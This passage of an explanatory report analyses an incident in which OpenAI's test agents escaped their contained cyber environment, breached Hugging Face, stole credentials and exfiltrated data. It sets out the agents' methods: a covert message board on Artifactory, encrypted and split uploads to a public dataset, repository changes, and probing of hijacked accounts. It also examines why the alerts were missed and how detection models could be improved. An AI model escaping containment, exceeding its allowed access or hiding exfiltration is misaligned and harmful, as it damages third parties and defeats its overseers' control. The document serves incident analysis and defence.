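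Hugging Face stopped the intrusion about two and a half days after the agents got in, which is fast compared with the median of 14 days to detection in Mandiant's data. But the agents had reached the most sensitive systems on the first day. According to noze, they stole the most powerful credential at 22:43 UTC on 11 July, and the last recorded action came more than 39 hours later.

### Reading the stolen data in the logs

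The agents split their data into pieces, compressed it and scrambled it with a key. According to noze, a plain scan of the logs found only 25% of the secrets the agents had taken. The investigators found the rest after they reproduced the key and decoded the traffic.

The two figures are equivalent, since four times a quarter is the whole. That total includes only the secrets the team could eventually decode. A secret that left in a form nobody decoded appears in neither count, so the plain scan may have found less than a quarter of all the secrets that left.

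An operator uses this list to decide which credentials to replace. If Hugging Face had replaced only those the plain scan found, at least three-quarters of the stolen secrets would have remained usable. The company also began replacing credentials more broadly as a precaution, which is safer when the list may be incomplete.

The volume of material added to the difficulty. Hugging Face used language models to reconstruct the timeline, extract signs of the attack and list the credentials involved, and reports that this took hours instead of days. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked requests that contained real attack commands, so the team switched to GLM-5.2, a model with openly available weights, on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials from leaving the company again. Willison (2026) quotes the timeline, which lists "the volume of evidence defenders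 must interpret" among the main things that AI attackers increase.

### What "no evidence of tampering" rests on

On 16 July, Hugging Face said it had "verified clean" its container images and published packages. It made a weaker claim about public models, datasets and applications, saying it had found no evidence of tampering. noze reports that the images and packages matched their expected digests. This is strong evidence that nobody had changed them, provided the agents could not also change the digests used for comparison.

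The weaker claim depends on the records that the investigators examined. Owners legitimately update their models and datasets, so a changed file is not suspicious in itself, and investigators have to check who made each change. The agents had also stolen real users' credentials, and a change made with one of these could look like the owner's own work, although the agents' logs would help to expose it.

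Accounts of what happened to the source code appear to conflict. noze reports that the agents gained write access but that a review found no unauthorised commits, branches or workflow changes. OpenAI reports that agents modified a private repository, opened a draft pull request (a proposal to merge a change) and triggered an automated workflow, which sent a signal over the network. Someone then closed the request and deleted the branch, and the change never reached a release. Both accounts can be true only if the review concerned changes that remained in the code. Inspecting the code after the attack would not reveal a deleted branch, so the operator also needs the event log. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, recommends reporting access, modification and publication separately, which would avoid this confusion.

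Hugging Face also relied on *network flow logs*, which record the destination and size of transfers but not their content. According to noze, the logs rule out bulk extraction from an internal database. They are much weaker evidence against small thefts. OpenAI describes a case in which agents encrypted a private 16 MB archive, split it into five parts and uploaded them to a public dataset. A terabyte of weights is more than 60,000 times as large. Flow logs could therefore provide good evidence that no one had copied a large model quickly, without revealing the theft of every password in the company.

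Hugging Face's final inventory lists five datasets as the only customer content the agents accessed, and all five appear to be connected with the benchmark or a related one. According to OpenAI, the agents also downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories, which are not customer content.

### What OpenAI noticed

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had received several warnings before the intrusion. Most of them were about Artifactory, a program that supplied software packages to the test environment. The agents used Artifactory to exchange messages and later to reach the internet.

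| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and unauthorised internet access | Those who led the response on 5 July were unaware of the board |
| 27 June | An alert for a *port sweep*, a search for open network services | On-call staff traced it to an ExploitGym test and let the test continue |
| 5 July | An alert after Artifactory failed | Staff found an administrator-level compromise, took Artifactory offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
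| 19 July | An alert for unusual identity-related requests | Staff stopped the tests and found a possible link to Hugging Face the next day |

The alert of 27 June came one day after the agents compromised Artifactory, so the detector was fast. The responders linked the activity to agents using Artifactory as a message board and a route into the network, but they misjudged how serious this was. A port sweep can happen innocently during a test of hacking skill. If half of all properly contained tests caused a port sweep, the alert alone could at most double the odds that the agents had escaped. But the message board and the use of Artifactory to reach other systems were much harder to explain as part of a contained test.

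OpenAI acknowledges that nobody understood the wider implications of the message board in May. The people who needed the information in July didn't have it, although it existed inside the company. The cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day. According to Fortune, OpenAI asked METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Their independent analysis was therefore not about the earlier alerts.

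OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, the day after the disclosure, but as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. The alert of 19 July gave no sign of a connection either. On 20 July, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files from an outside account that the agents had used for storage, and warned Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response.

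The match was strong evidence but not proof, because some of the credentials the agents used had been public, and an unrelated attacker could have found them too. Hugging Face then confirmed that it had found the same storage account and the hostname of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its own investigation. Three matching identifiers made coincidence unlikely. OpenAI announced its agents' role on 21 July, eight days after the intrusion ended. Each company had held part of the evidence for days, and they connected the incidents quickly once they compared specific identifiers.

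### Comparison with the statistical models

Methods that add up evidence are well suited to detecting an intruder this active. In the running example, where alerts appear in 20% of compromised hours, CUSUM takes about 31 hours to detect a compromise. The agents gained administrator access in less than half that time, but they probably caused alerts much more often. If alerts appeared in 80% of hours, the same CUSUM would reach its threshold in about five hours.

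The decision models assume that the operator acts as soon as the evidence reaches a threshold. This appears not to have happened at Hugging Face and clearly did not happen at OpenAI. If the evidence reaches the threshold at 20:00 on a Saturday and nobody reads the alert until 08:00 on Monday, the operator loses 36 hours, far more than a better detector could have saved. An operator should therefore measure detection delay until a person or program responds, and include weekends in its tests.

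According to noze, the credential stolen on 11 July gave access to several clusters because of an old configuration error. A filter that tracked each cluster separately would have underestimated the probability of compromise for any cluster without alerts of its own. The operator can avoid this by linking systems in the model when they share a credential, so that evidence of its theft raises the probability of compromise for every system it opens.

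A hidden Markov model also does not account for what the intruder learned if the operator marks a system as "safe" again after each clean-up. On 19 July, agents using a different OpenAI model found key material that earlier agents had left in readable storage, and used it to create new administrator credentials without needing a surviving foothold. An operator could add a state, "clean but with exposed secrets", in which another compromise is more likely until staff have replaced every secret.

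The agents' behaviour also changed, with nearly seven times as many actions on the busiest day as on the quietest. This probably mattered little here, because even on 10 July, the quietest day, they averaged 47 actions an hour, while a patient thief might take fewer than that in a week.

One detected intrusion cannot establish a detection rate. It is not a random sample of intrusions, because companies can't publish accounts of intrusions they never notice. Even if it were, detecting one intrusion out of one would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true detection rate as low as 5%.

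An earlier episode gives some idea of how a quieter attack might fare. The Straits Times' *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that OpenAI's agents hijacked two user accounts and sent oddly formatted files to Hugging Face's servers from 13 May. Researchers found no evidence that this led to a breach. OpenAI disclosed part of the episode in August, and Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher, later uncovered the wider probing. It is not publicly known whether Hugging Face's monitoring raised an alert in May. A careful thief would also probably not leave a log of thousands of actions on an outside machine for investigators to retrieve.
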